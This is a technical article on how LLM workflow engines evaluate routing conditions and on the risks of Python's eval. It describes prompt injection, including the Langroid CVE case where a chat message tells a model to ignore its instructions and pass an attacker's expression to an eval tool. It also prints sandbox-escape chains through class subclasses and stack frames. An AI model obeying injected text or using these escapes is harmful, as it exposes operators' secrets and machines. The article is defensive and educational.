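# Restricted expression evaluation and injection risks in LLM workflow engines

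## How does an LLM workflow engine choose the next step?

An LLM workflow engine is software that runs a defined graph of steps, some of them calls to a large language model (LLM), and passes data between them. At many points more than one step could come next, and the engine often chooses by evaluating a condition, which is a short expression, such as `confidence >= 0.9`, over data from earlier steps. Restricted expression evaluation means running such an expression without access to most of what the underlying programming language can do. The restriction matters because an expression is code, and much of the text passing through the engine comes from a model or from strangers, such as the sender of an email the model has read.

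Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths connect the models and their tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. Agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps is unpredictable, while workflows suit well-defined tasks. One common workflow pattern is routing, in which a first step classifies an input and the engine sends it to a follow-up step made for that class. Anthropic gives the example of customer service, where general questions, refund requests and technical problems each go to a different process.

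The parts of a workflow have different names in different products. LangChain's *Graph API*, the documentation for the widely used Python library LangGraph, calls them state, nodes and edges. The state is the shared record that steps read and update. Nodes are the steps, which are ordinary functions that may or may not call a model. Edges determine what runs next. A node returns only the entries it wants to change, and by default the new values overwrite the old ones. Any node can write to any entry, so a condition that reads `confidence` gets the most recently written value, regardless of which node wrote it.

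### One ticket from start to finish

Take a shop that wants to pay simple refunds without making anyone wait. Its workflow has a step in which a model reads the support ticket and writes three things to the state: `category` (text), `confidence` (a number from 0 to 1) and `summary` (free text). A condition then sends refund tickets with high confidence to an automatic refund and everything else to a member of staff. In a generic configuration format, the step might look like this:

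```yaml
classify:
  prompt: |
    Read this support ticket. Return its category, your confidence
    from 0 to 1, and a one-sentence summary.
    Ticket: {{ ticket.body }}
  output: { category: text, confidence: number, summary: text }
  next:
    - when: state.category == "refund" and state.confidence >= 0.9
      go_to: refund
    - go_to: human_review
```

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The engine first fills in the template, a text with placeholders usually written in double braces. It replaces `{{ ticket.body }}` with the customer's message and sends the result to the model as one continuous text.

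The model returns a small structured record with the category "refund", a confidence of 0.94, and a summary mentioning the kettle and the lid. The engine checks the record against the declared types and stores it in the state. This check can confirm that `confidence` is a number, but not that 0.94 is correct.

The engine then parses the condition into two comparisons joined by `and`, looks up the two names in the state, and compares "refund" with "refund" and 0.94 with 0.9. Both comparisons are true, so the engine takes the first route. The refund step is plain code that calls the shop's payment system. If the model had written 0.71, the engine would have taken the second route and a person would have opened the ticket.

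The engine inserts `summary` into the template of a later step, perhaps one in which a second model drafts the reply to the customer, but the condition does not use it. A value written by a model can therefore affect a workflow either when a condition evaluates it or when another model reads it.

Published examples closely resemble this one. In Microsoft's *Move Agent Orchestration/Workflows out of Code with Agent Framework Declarative Workflows 1.0* (2026), a triage agent classifies a support request, and a condition on the category routes it to a billing, sales or support agent. A Microsoft tutorial handles incoming email the same way. A spam-detection agent returns structured data, the workflow stores it in shared state, and conditional edges route the email to the right handler.

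### Ways to write a branch

In LangGraph, the developer writes the branch as a Python function. The library calls it with the current state, and it returns the name of the next node. Because the branch is part of the application's own code, LangGraph has no separate condition language to parse at run time.

Other engines put the branch in a YAML file instead of the program. YAML is an indented text format that developers use for configuration. JamJet's *YAML workflows* gives an example that the refund desk could use almost unchanged. If `state.confidence >= 0.9`, the run goes to `done`. If the value is lower but at least 0.5, it goes to `refine`, and otherwise it goes to a default called `escalate`. The expressions use a simple subset of Python. Julep's *Python Expression* and FlowEngine's *Condition Expressions* also describe task files that take Python expressions. In FlowEngine, a condition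 can read data stored several levels deep, such as the quantity of the first item in an order.

Microsoft's *Conductor*, an open-source command-line tool, uses the Python template language Jinja2. One YAML file defines the whole workflow: the agents (Conductor's term for model steps), their prompts, the outputs each must return, and the routes out of each step. A route can have a condition, written on a `when` line. Conductor checks the routes in order and takes the first whose condition is true. A route with no `when` line applies if no earlier route matched. In Microsoft's example, an architect agent writes a design document, and a reviewer agent returns a score and a true-or-false field named `approved`. If `approved` is true, the run ends; otherwise, the document goes back to the architect.

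Microsoft's *Conductor* uses iteration limits and timeouts to stop such a loop. According to its skill file, a set of instructions that teaches coding agents to use the tool, the highest permitted limit is 500 iterations. Each agent runs in its own session with no shared conversation, so it receives other agents' outputs only as context passed along by the engine. By default an agent receives all earlier outputs, but the workflow author can narrow this to the previous step or a list of named dependencies. The workflow author can also add a human gate, which pauses the run and routes based on a person's choice, or a script step, which runs a shell command and can then choose the next step based on whether the command succeeded.

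Some products use a small language designed only for expressions, such as Power Fx in Microsoft's declarative workflows or CEL in Agno. An example in Agno's *CEL Expressions* tests whether the previous step's output contains the word "TECHNICAL". This relies on the classifier answering with one word, as its prompt instructs. If it answered "this is not a TECHNICAL problem", the test would still pass and the request would go to the wrong agent.

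Conditions in Sim, a workflow platform, are JavaScript expressions. Sim's documentation shows a moderation gate in which a model returns a number called `toxicity` and the expression blocks anything above 0.7. The Condition block itself does not call a model. Sim has a separate Router for decisions that depend on intent or unstructured text.

Hive, a framework for building agents, has edge types for both expression-based and model-based branching. A `CONDITIONAL` edge evaluates a restricted Python expression such as `output.confidence > 0.8`. An `LLM_DECIDE` edge uses a model to decide whether to proceed, given the goal, the state, the previous step's output and a description of the edge.

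### Why the condition sits in a configuration file

A developer could write each of these branches as a line of ordinary code, as LangGraph's users do. The main reason to move them into a separate file is to make changes easier to review. If someone lowers the refund threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, the change appears as one altered line in a file that a finance manager can read. Microsoft makes this argument for both of its products, saying that Conductor's files are as diffable as build configuration files and that declarative workflows let a product owner check how a workflow behaves without reading framework code.

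*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a system built at PayPal that compiles a workflow into a JSON file that any of several backends can run. The paper reports that adding a tool or changing a workflow took 2.0 hours, compared with 8.5 for an ordinary program, and that teams could undo a bad change at once by restoring the earlier configuration. It is believable that the system saves time, but the amount is less certain because the evaluation covers 1,000 sessions in one business, gives a single figure for each approach and includes no other configuration-based system.

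Cost is another reason. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, so an engine that uses a model to choose the next step adds a charge for every choice. Conductor uses no tokens for routing, however often a loop repeats. In the architect-and-reviewer loop, though, both agents still use tokens on every pass.

Predictability probably matters more than either. Kizen's *Agentic workflow conditions* advises customers against using a model for date comparisons, numeric tests or anything else with a computable answer, since the model adds variance and sometimes picks the wrong route. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) go further and never let the model choose the path. An expert writes the procedure as source code, and the code calls the model for bounded jobs such as reading an error log. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of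 trip planning under constraints, their system passed 35.56% of tasks and broke 11 constraints, while the best earlier system running on the same model passed 18.00% and broke 275. Their system averaged 10.2 steps, against 14.0 for an agent that plans as it goes.

These results support fixed procedures in general more than fixed branching in particular. The code in Qiu and colleagues' system also checked the constraints, for instance by rejecting a restaurant that the plan had already used, and those checks alone could account for much of the drop in violations. They also argue for branches in code, and they wrote theirs in Python. Putting the branch in a configuration file makes it easy to review and quick to change, but unlike a branch in compiled or imported code, it then needs a component that evaluates a string while the workflow is running.

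Branching is deterministic in that the same state always leads to the same branch. But in the refund workflow a model writes the state, so identical tickets can lead to different branches. If two identical tickets get confidence scores of 0.91 and 0.88 on different runs, the workflow pays one customer and makes the other wait.

### Who supplies the text

Four parties can put text into a workflow, and they have very different amounts of power over it.

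The workflow author writes the templates, the conditions and the list of steps. In the refund example, this is the person who chose 0.9. PayPal's system can load workflows from a database or a cache while it runs, so anyone with write access to that storage is in effect an author. A model can also be an author. Hive lets a Builder agent create edges to suit a goal, and Qiu and colleagues have a model draft the first version of a workflow for a developer to refine. Conductor's skill file includes an instruction for coding agents not to create workflow files unless the user explicitly asks, which implies that they can create them.

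On a shared platform, users who don't know each other write their own workflows. If one server runs workflows for many customers, the conditions one customer writes run on a machine that may also hold other customers' passwords and data.

An outsider has no account. Examples are the customer with the broken kettle and the owner of any web page that a research step fetches. Outsiders directly control only the content they send.

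In the refund workflow, the model reads an outsider's message before it writes `category`, `confidence` and `summary`, so the message can influence all three fields.

That dependence allows prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow instructions its operator did not give. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single text, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had kept the two apart. The model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Injection is indirect when the instruction arrives inside data. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it, or a customer could end a complaint with a sentence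 asking for a confidence of 1.0.

Remote code execution (RCE) is a different kind of harm, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on the host machine. A successful prompt injection at the refund desk costs the shop the price of a kettle, while RCE could expose the payment credentials and everything else the engine's process can read. RCE is also harder to achieve, because the outsider's text has to reach the evaluator as part of an expression, and the expression language has to give a comparison some way to reach files, the network or the operating system. The refund workflow supplies the outsider's text only as a value to compare.

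In security terms, a design trusts a party when nothing in it would stop that party's text from doing harm. The engines differ considerably in how far they trust whoever writes the branch. *YAML Agent Reference*, the manual for an engine that runs Python from its YAML files, is the most explicit about this, stating that the file's author has full access to the file system, the network and any secrets passed to the engine.

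| Engine | Form of the branch | Who writes it | What limits the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Python function | a developer of the application | nothing; the function is part of the program |
| *YAML Agent Reference* | Python that the engine runs directly | anyone whose file the engine loads | nothing; the manual advises loading only files one wrote or reviewed |
| FlowEngine | Python expression | the file's author | an allow-list (a list of what is permitted, with all else refused) |
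| Hive | Python expression, or a model's choice | a developer or the Builder agent | an allow-list for expressions; for the model, the edges on offer |
| Microsoft | Jinja2 expression in Conductor | the file's author | little, since the same file may contain shell commands |

The Conductor row shows why the strictness of a condition language is hard to judge in isolation. Someone who can add a script step to a workflow file does not need to inject a command through a `when` line. Restricting the expression protects the machine from the person who writes the condition only if that person has no easier way to run code, which a customer of a shared platform normally shouldn't have. It also helps when text from a less trusted party ends up in an expression by mistake. Sim guards against one such mistake by passing most environment values, including secrets, to the expression as strings, so a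 stray quotation mark in a password cannot be interpreted as JavaScript.

None of these limits restricts the value of `confidence`. If the model returned 0.94, every engine in the table would accept it and act on it, because conditions are meant to act on such values. David C relays a rule of thumb from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that once a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A customer may request a refund but not approve one, so under that rule the classifying step may not approve one either. Before paying, the shop would have to check something the customer cannot alter, such as the order record, or have a member of staff approve the refund.

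## What does Python's eval do when its globals are restricted?

Python's `eval` runs a string as an expression and returns the result. For an engine written in Python, it is the shortest way to evaluate a condition from a configuration file. The engine can also pass `eval` two dictionaries of names, called globals and locals. A restricted eval is a call in which the globals contain only a chosen list of names. How much this keeps from the expression depends on a detail of name lookup that is easy to get wrong, as the developers of at least one LLM framework did.

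### From string to value

With shorter names, the refund condition is `category == "refund" and confidence >= 0.9`. Python first parses this string into a syntax tree, the structured form of the expression, which here is an `and` with a comparison on each side. The string must be an expression, so a statement such as `import os` or `x = 1` causes a syntax error. Python then compiles the tree into a code object, a list of instructions that the interpreter runs. An engine can keep this object and pass it to `eval` on every run instead of parsing the string again.

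Python looks up names only in that last step. When the interpreter reaches `category`, it looks in the locals, then the globals, then the builtins, which are functions available everywhere without an import, such as `len`, `open` and `__import__`. If the name is in none of these places, Python raises a `NameError`. According to the Python documentation's *Execution model*, this lookup happens at run time, so a spelling mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. If the workflow author types `confidense`, the condition still compiles and works for every billing question, because `and` stops at the first false comparison, but the first refund ticket causes the error.

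Python looks up builtins last, so a number stored in the state as `max` hides the builtin, and a condition that calls `max(...)` will try to call the number. Code nested inside an expression also skips the locals. In `any(category == c for c in allowed)`, the part in brackets runs as a separate function, which looks for `category` in the globals. If the engine passed the state as locals, the condition fails with a `NameError` even though `category` has a value. Passing the state in the globals avoids this.

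### Where the builtins come from

The interpreter looks up the builtins under the key `__builtins__` in the globals. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in functions*, if the globals dictionary lacks that key, `eval` inserts a reference to the full set of builtins before it parses the string. An expression can therefore still use every builtin when a developer passes an empty dictionary to block access to them.

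In a 2008 mailing-list thread, a developer reported that he had passed `eval` a dictionary containing only `a`, and that `eval` had added a second entry, `__builtins__`, which was interfering with his web application. Booth (2008), in *eval modifies passed dict*, replied that Python was behaving correctly and that the manual was wrong to describe the insertion as a copy of all the current globals. Ten years later, Python's developers rewrote the passage in *bpo-22057*, which notes that an expression can call `print` even when the caller supplies an empty dictionary.

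The Python documentation used to suggest that replacing `__builtins__` with a custom dictionary gave a weak form of restricted execution. Ceder (2017), in *Status of __builtins__ is not totally clear*, proposed deleting that sentence, and it has since been removed. The current documentation says such a replacement is "not a security mechanism", because the code can still reach all the builtins. It also classes `__builtins__` as an implementation detail that other Python implementations may not use, so a restriction that works in CPython, the standard interpreter, may do nothing elsewhere.

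Suppose an engine's module has imported `os`, Python's module for operating-system functions, and the function calling `eval` has a local variable named `api_key`. The table compares the possible calls, leaving out the state, which a real engine would add to one of the dictionaries.

| Call | Names it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `eval(expr)` | none | `api_key`, `os` and all builtins |
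| `eval(expr, locals={})` | `api_key` | `os` and all builtins |
| `eval(expr, {})` | `api_key` and `os` | all builtins, including `open` and `__import__` |
| `eval(expr, {"__builtins__": {"len": len}})` | `api_key`, `os` and every builtin except `len` | `len`, and the attributes of any value in the expression |

With empty globals, an expression that mentions `os` fails, but it can still load the module another way. In *Eval really is dangerous*, Batchelder (2012) showed that an expression can call `__import__`, the builtin function that the `import` statement relies on. When he also supplied an empty `__builtins__`, that call raised a `NameError`. He could still crash the interpreter by starting from an ordinary value and following its attributes to Python's internal classes.

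None of the four calls limits time or memory either. An expression that raises 9 to an enormous power uses no names, and it can occupy the process until someone stops it.

Some engines deliberately leave the builtins available. Apache Burr's *Conditions/Transitions*, the manual page for a Python workflow library, describes a function called `expr` that runs a condition through plain `eval` with `globals=None`. This exposes a little more than an empty dictionary would, since `eval` then uses the globals of the module that called it. Burr needs the builtins for conditions such as `len(x) > 3`, and its developers state that the call is not a sandbox. They tell users to pass `expr` only strings that a developer has written, and they offer `safe_expr` for conditions from dashboards, YAML files or users. This is reasonable as long as everyone who adds a condition knows which function the application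 calls.

### The Langroid advisory

Langroid is a Python framework for building LLM applications. Its `TableChatAgent` component answers questions about a table of data. The model writes an expression for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and Langroid evaluates it. If a user asks for the average age of a group of customers, the model might write `df["age"].mean()`, where `df` is the table. The model in the refund workflow supplied only values, not code.

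In July 2026 MITRE's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) disclosed a critical sandbox escape in this component and in Langroid's `VectorStore`, which searches stored documents. (A CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed software vulnerability, and a sandbox escape is code reaching functions or data that its restricted environment was meant to withhold.) OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, traces the problem to the same call in two files:

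```python
eval(code, vars, {})
```

The model supplies the string `code`, `vars` supplies the globals, and the empty dictionary at the end supplies the locals. Python looks for a name in the locals, then the globals, then the builtins, so emptying the locals, which was meant to sandbox the expression, had no effect on the other two. Because `vars` had no `__builtins__` key, Python inserted the full set of builtins, and an expression could call `__import__` just as it could with the empty globals in the table.

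An attacker can exploit this just by getting a message to the agent. In the demonstration that OSV reproduces, the attacker uses a chat message to tell the model to ignore its instructions and call the evaluation tool with an exact expression. The model copies the expression into the tool call and Langroid evaluates it, creating a new file on the host machine. The prompt injection thus leads directly to remote code execution.

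Version 0.65.2 fixes the flaw, which affects every earlier version. MITRE lists its severity as 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale. An attacker can exploit it over the network without an account or a mistake by anyone else. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a public proof of concept, which it ranks one level below active attacks, and judged that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control.

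That score describes an installation with the `full_eval` setting switched on. According to Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag*, the setting is off by default, and while it is off Langroid checks each expression against a list of permitted table operations before evaluating it. Switching it on skips the check and gives the model access to all of pandas. Langroid introduced the check in version 0.53.15 in response to a code injection flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), and repaired it in 0.59.32 after the bypass described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026).

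Langroid recommends `full_eval=True` only when all input comes from trusted sources. A company that lets only its own analysts use the agent still doesn't meet this condition if the model reads free text that customers entered in the table.

### An engine with a chosen list

The expression engine in dataknobs, a set of Python packages for building chatbots, uses the fourth kind of call in the table, with a longer list. Its chatbots can run a "wizard", a conversation that moves through fixed stages. At each stage, dataknobs extracts data from the user's message, checks it against a schema, and picks the next stage. The *Wizard Config Builder* defines the condition for each move between stages as a Python expression that can read a dictionary called `data`. One example starts a survey if `data.get('_intent') == 'start_survey'`.

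dataknobs' *Safe Expression Engine* lists everything that an expression may call:

- the type constructors `str`, `int`, `float`, `bool`, `list`, `dict`, `tuple` and `set`
- the functions `len`, `min`, `max`, `abs`, `round`, `sorted`, `isinstance`, `enumerate`, `range` and `zip`

The constants `True`, `False` and `None` are available too, along with the lower-case spellings `true`, `false`, `null` and `none`, because people who write YAML tend to type those.

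dataknobs also names eleven functions that it withholds, among them `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` and `__import__`. That second list is only an illustration, since the engine leaves out anything that isn't on the first. It leaves out some harmless functions as well, such as `sum` and `any`, so a workflow author who wants to add up the prices in an order has to ask a developer for help. One less obvious entry among the eleven is `getattr`, which fetches an attribute whose name is given as a string. With it, an expression could assemble a forbidden attribute name from pieces while running, and no inspection of the source text would find the name.

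State enters through an argument called `scope`, a dictionary in which each key becomes a variable. The refund condition needs a small change to run here. dataknobs' examples pass `data` as an ordinary dictionary, and Python reads dictionary entries with `.get(...)` or square brackets, not with a dot followed by the entry's name:

```python
result = safe_eval(
    "data.get('category') == 'refund' and data.get('confidence', 0) >= 0.9",
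    scope={"data": {"category": "refund", "confidence": 0.94}},
    coerce_bool=True,
    default=False,
)
```

With these values the result is `True`. If the model had left out the confidence, the second `.get` would have returned its default of `0` and the result would have been `False`. If the scope also held a `summary` containing Python code, Python would still treat it as a string. Supplying a value as a variable, instead of pasting it into the text of the expression, is called binding.

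The last two arguments handle untidy results. In Python, `and` returns one of its two operands, so a condition like `data.get('name') and data.get('email')` can return an email address. With `coerce_bool=True`, the engine converts that to `True`. The conversion follows Python's rule that any non-empty string is true, including "false". If a model writes "false" as text into a field called `approved`, a condition that only reads the field will pass.

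The engine returns the `default` value when evaluation fails. For example, if the model writes its confidence as the text "high", Python raises an error because it can't compare text with 0.9, and dataknobs catches the error and returns `False`. This is safe for the refund condition, because a false result sends the ticket to a member of staff. But if the rule instead sent tickets with a confidence below 0.9 to staff and paid the rest, the same error would also give `False`, and the shop would pay. `False` is a safe default only if the risky step needs a true condition. An engine can avoid the problem by checking the result's separate `success` field, which the shorter function `safe_eval_value` discards.

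Besides limiting the builtins to a list of names, dataknobs walks through an expression's syntax tree before running it and rejects any name or attribute that begins and ends with two underscores. The second check is there because an expression can get around the restricted builtins by moving from one object to another through such attributes, as Batchelder's did. Setting `restrict_builtins=False` switches off both protections and is reserved for trusted code. As with Langroid's `full_eval`, the risk is that someone chooses this setting for convenience and later connects the engine to text from a model.

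A restricted list is still worth having, largely because it catches ordinary mistakes. `type`, `id`, `input` and `filter` are natural field names, but they are also Python builtins. Suppose an engine exposes each state entry as its own variable, and a condition reads `type == "refund"` when the state has no `type` entry. With the full builtins, Python compares the builtin `type` with the string "refund" and gets `False` without raising an error, so every refund ticket goes to the wrong place. With dataknobs' list, the same condition raises a `NameError` that names the missing variable. The list also catches a condition that calls `input()`, which could wait forever for input on a server.

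Restricting `__builtins__` also stops direct calls by name to the functions it omits, whether the expression's author is careless or hostile. The expression in the Langroid demonstration called `__import__` directly, so omitting that function from `__builtins__` would have stopped it with a `NameError`.

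## Why can an expression reach dangerous code without any dangerous builtins?

Leaving `__import__` out of the builtins only removes its entry from one dictionary. The function stays in memory because the rest of the program needs it, and other objects still refer to it. A restricted eval controls which names an expression can look up, but not which attributes it can read. Every Python value has attributes, so an expression that holds any value can follow attributes from object to object.

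In a Python mailing-list exchange with Ben Laurie, Ka-Ping Yee described what a language would need to prevent this. Code could get an object only by receiving a reference to it from something it already held, and could use the object only through its declared interface. Whoever ran the code would then control what it could do by choosing the references it started with. Yee wrote that Python falls short because it gives code many other ways to reach an object's internals. Debuggers and test tools depend on these, so Python cannot simply remove them.

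### From an empty tuple to the list of classes

Batchelder's demonstration starts from `()`, an empty tuple (a fixed sequence of values in Python). Writing a tuple doesn't require any names, so an expression can create one even when globals and builtins are empty.

```python
()                                            # an empty tuple
().__class__                                  # its class, tuple
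().__class__.__bases__[0]                     # the class that tuple builds on, object
().__class__.__bases__[0].__subclasses__()    # a list of classes
```

Every value has a reference to its class, and every class has references to its base classes, the ones it builds on. Following these references always leads to `object`, the root of Python's classes. `object` is normally a builtin, so this only recovers something that the restriction had hidden. But calling `__subclasses__()` on `object` lists its direct subclasses, which include a large share of the classes that Python and the program's libraries have loaded. Repeating the call on each subclass gives the rest.

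The tuple is only a convenient start. The number 0.9 in the refund condition would lead to the same list.

An expression can call any class on the list to create an object. Which classes are available depends on what the surrounding program has loaded. If any part of the engine has loaded Python's `subprocess` module, the list includes `Popen`, the class that starts other programs, and the expression can use it without an import. An engine with database drivers and web clients offers more classes than a bare interpreter does. Batchelder picked out classes by comparing their names with a string. He found the classes for functions and compiled code, built a function out of meaningless bytes, and crashed the interpreter by calling it. He also used the class behind Python's `quit` command to end the process cleanly.

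An expression can also reach the original builtins. An example that Batchelder later added from a Reddit thread uses a class in Python's `warnings` module. Objects of that class keep a reference to the module, and the module's globals have their own `__builtins__` entry with the full set. When an engine passes a short list of builtins to `eval`, it replaces the entry in only one dictionary, and all the other modules keep their original entries.

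### Functions and stack frames

A Python function looks up global names when it runs, so it has an ordinary attribute, `__globals__`, that refers to the globals of the module that defined it. An expression that reaches almost any function written in Python can follow this attribute to the module's settings and imports, and to the builtins. Even a builtin on the allow-list can expose the others. For example, `len` has an attribute that refers to the builtins module.

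Batchelder (2013), in *Finding Python 3 builtins*, wrote a script to search for such paths. It went through the subclasses of `object`, tried to create objects from each with a few stock arguments, and followed attributes and dictionary entries about ten steps deep, printing the path to anything that contained both `open` and `__import__`. It found many paths, including some through the modules for regular expressions and for operating-system functions, so an engine that hid the `warnings` class would have closed only one of them.

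An expression can reach the engine's own variables through stack frames. A frame is Python's record of one function call. It holds the call's local variables, references to its globals and builtins, and, while the call is running, a link to the caller's frame. An expression that gets hold of its own frame can follow these links to the frame of the engine function that called `eval` and read a local variable such as `api_key`, even though the restricted eval hid that name.

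Exceptions are one source of frames. When an error occurs, Python builds a traceback that refers to the frames the error passed through, but catching the error takes a statement, which `eval` rejects. Generators matter more for conditions because an expression can create one, as in `(x for x in items)`. A generator pauses between values, so it has to keep its own frame.

### Format strings

Python's `format` method fills placeholders in a string, and a placeholder can read attributes of the value passed to it. `'{0.__class__}'.format(42)`, for example, returns a string naming the class of 42. Ronacher (2016) described the danger in *Be Careful with Python's New-Style String Format*, after learning that the method could be used to bypass Jinja2's sandbox. He released a fix for Jinja2 the same day. In his example, a web application lets a user choose the format of a log line and passes an `event`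 object to it. The user can write a placeholder that goes from the event to its constructor, then to the constructor's globals, and then to the application's secret key, which appears in the log.

An attack can work even when an outsider controls only part of the format string. In *Ensure that all format string functions are passed a static string*, a guide from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, the developer writes the template but appends the customer's name before formatting it. A "name" that contains a placeholder can then print an encryption key. The guide recommends keeping the template constant and passing the name as a value, using a simpler template class whose placeholders cannot include attributes. If outsiders must write format strings, Ronacher suggests a custom formatter that rejects any attribute beginning with an underscore.

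Formatting returns text, so this route mostly exposes secrets and does not by itself give an expression a function to call. It is easy to miss because the attribute names are inside a string. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Asteval package* lists a 2025 CVE for it in a Python expression evaluator.

### The ticket as a dictionary and as a client object

So far the expression has had to find its own way to something dangerous. An engine can also put it there. Suppose the shop wants its conditions to use more of the ticket, such as the customer's country. A developer could copy the extra field into the state, or could save the trouble and pass the object that the helpdesk's client library returns:

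```python
# a plain dictionary
scope = {"ticket": {"category": "refund", "country": "NL"}}

# a client object
scope = {"ticket": helpdesk.get_ticket(4711)}
```

The dictionary contains two strings. Its methods are written in C and have no `__globals__`, so it gives an attacker little more than an empty tuple would.

The client object may have methods such as `reply` and `delete`, which a condition can call without using underscores. To make those methods work, client libraries often store the connection on each object they return. The connection needs the shop's helpdesk password, so an expression could read that password through two ordinary attributes. The object's methods are also Python functions, and their globals give access to everything the client library has imported.

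Some of this harm can happen without an attacker. If a workflow author mistakenly types `ticket.close()` instead of `ticket.closed` in a condition, the engine closes a ticket every time it checks that condition.

Ronacher makes the same distinction for format strings. With only built-in values such as numbers, a placeholder at worst reveals some internal text, but objects whose classes are written in Python make it dangerous. Copying the needed fields into a dictionary is therefore worth the extra line of code. It makes the password and the delete method harder to reach, although it does not confine a hostile expression, which can still start from `()`.

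### Exhaustion without an escape

An expression can also stop the engine without reaching dangerous code. Python's integers have no fixed maximum size, and Python evaluates a chain of powers from the right, so `9**9**9` means 9 to the power of 387,420,489, a number with about 370 million digits. A commenter on Batchelder's post gave a version with two more nines, which uses up all available memory.

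A condition whose text is harmless can still be dangerous to evaluate because of the values it reads. Suppose an engine retries a failed step and waits twice as long each time, using the condition `state.waited >= 2 ** state.retries`. If a model writes 10,000,000,000 into `retries`, the result needs more than a gigabyte of memory and takes a very long time to calculate. The engine would need to limit the size of the number, because correctly binding it as a number rather than as code doesn't prevent this.

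A timer inside Python is a poor way to stop a slow expression, because Python runs the timer's handler only between instructions, and raising one integer to the power of another is a single instruction, however long it takes. Limits set by the operating system work better. In a 2016 thread on Python's developer mailing list, one participant ran two short lines that made a list extend itself forever, and Windows froze until he held down the power button. Another ran the same lines in a process with a memory limit and quickly got a `MemoryError`.

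Resource exhaustion doesn't expose or change data, so a company that runs its own workflows can restart the process and correct the condition that caused it. On a shared platform, one customer's condition can stop everyone else's workflows, which is a good reason to treat exhaustion as a security problem there.

### Three attempts to close the routes

Python used to come with a module, `rexec`, for running untrusted code. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes the idea behind it, in which a trusted supervisor creates a "padded cell" with limited permissions and runs the untrusted code inside. `rexec` offered restricted versions of `eval`, `exec` and `import`. The interpreter also blocked some sensitive operations, such as modifying classes, whenever code ran with a substitute set of builtins.

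Python 2.2 then introduced new-style classes, which inherit from `object` and unite classes with built-in types. In December 2002, *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?* (Pedroni, 2002) showed that the ban on modifying classes did not cover them. Inside `rexec`, an assignment to an old-style class raised an error, but the same assignment to a new-style class succeeded. The break was minor, but Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, replied in the same thread that the module was "never going to be safe", and argued that Python would never change slowly enough for developers to fix security holes faster than new code created them (Van Rossum, 2002). Three weeks later he committed a change that made `rexec` raise an error on every use (*python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47*, 2003). Python 3 no longer includes the module, according to Python's *rexec*.

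PostgreSQL had relied on `rexec` to let users write database functions in Python. When its developers asked about a substitute, van Rossum replied in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+* that none existed, and that a fix would mean rethinking the security of everything the new classes had touched. PostgreSQL's *PL/Python* describes Python as an "untrusted" language, in which only administrators may create functions, and says a trusted version might follow if Python gains a secure way to execute code.

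In February 2009 a developer known as tav tried to revive Python's restricted mode. He thought only the list of subclasses and the attributes of generators still leaked, so a six-line patch would be enough, as van Rossum (2009) and others discussed. To win people over, he published `safelite.py` in *Challenge* (tav, 2009). It provided a function for reading files, and he promised dinner to the first person who used it to write one. Crashes and resource exhaustion did not count.

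Victor Stinner won the dinner with the builtin `reload`, which loads a module afresh. tav announced the result 85 minutes after posting the challenge. *Challenge* (Holden, 2009) quotes another break, which exploited the way `safelite.py` checked file modes. `safelite.py` opened a file only if the mode equalled "r", for reading. The attacker passed a string that contained "w", for writing, but whose class redefined the equality test so that it matched "r". A third attacker replaced the builtin `isinstance`. The trusted code called it to check an open file, and so passed the file object to the attacker's replacement. tav concluded from these breaks that trusted code must never assume anything about the state of its globals. When someone pointed out that tracebacks also lead to frames, tav added a seventh line to the patch.

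Stinner thought that tav had found something worthwhile and built on it. He released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010, with what Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, describes as an allow-list for builtins and a deny-list (a list of what is refused, with all else permitted) for the attributes of objects. A chat bot on a French Python channel ran whatever code people sent it inside the sandbox, and most of them were trying to get out. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, tells what followed:

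| When | Problem | What Stinner did |
|---|---|---|
| three months after release | code could change the `__builtins__` dictionary and so tamper with the sandbox's own functions | blocked common ways to delete dictionary entries |
| just after that fix | code could make the same change through `dict.__init__()` | blocked that method |
| seven months later | the timeout did not stop long calculations in C code, and a class attribute could crash the interpreter | removed the timeout and blocked the attribute |
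| autumn 2013 | `compile()` revealed the contents of files | blocked `compile()` |
| autumn 2013 | a traceback led to the frames of trusted code | blocked three attributes of tracebacks and frames |

Attackers found the last two holes in pysandbox in under a day, during a security challenge. The first, which made Stinner lose faith in the project, used `compile()`. This function takes source text and a file name, which Python uses to label errors. If the text contains a syntax error, Python opens the named file and shows the line where the error should be. An attacker could therefore use `compile()`, which isn't meant for reading files, to read any file line by line.

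Stinner concluded that a sandbox inside CPython depends on all of CPython being correct. Two of CPython's source directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C, and one bug anywhere could be enough to break the sandbox. The protections had also made the sandbox nearly useless, because programs could no longer delete a dictionary entry. He advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013) said in *The pysandbox project is broken* that this had long been the standard answer.

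This history is strong evidence against running arbitrary Python programs in a restricted interpreter, but weaker evidence about workflow conditions. `safelite.py` and pysandbox had to contain whole programs, and several of the breaks used statements that workflow conditions don't need, such as those that define a class with a false equality test or catch an exception.

### Could a small enough subset hold?

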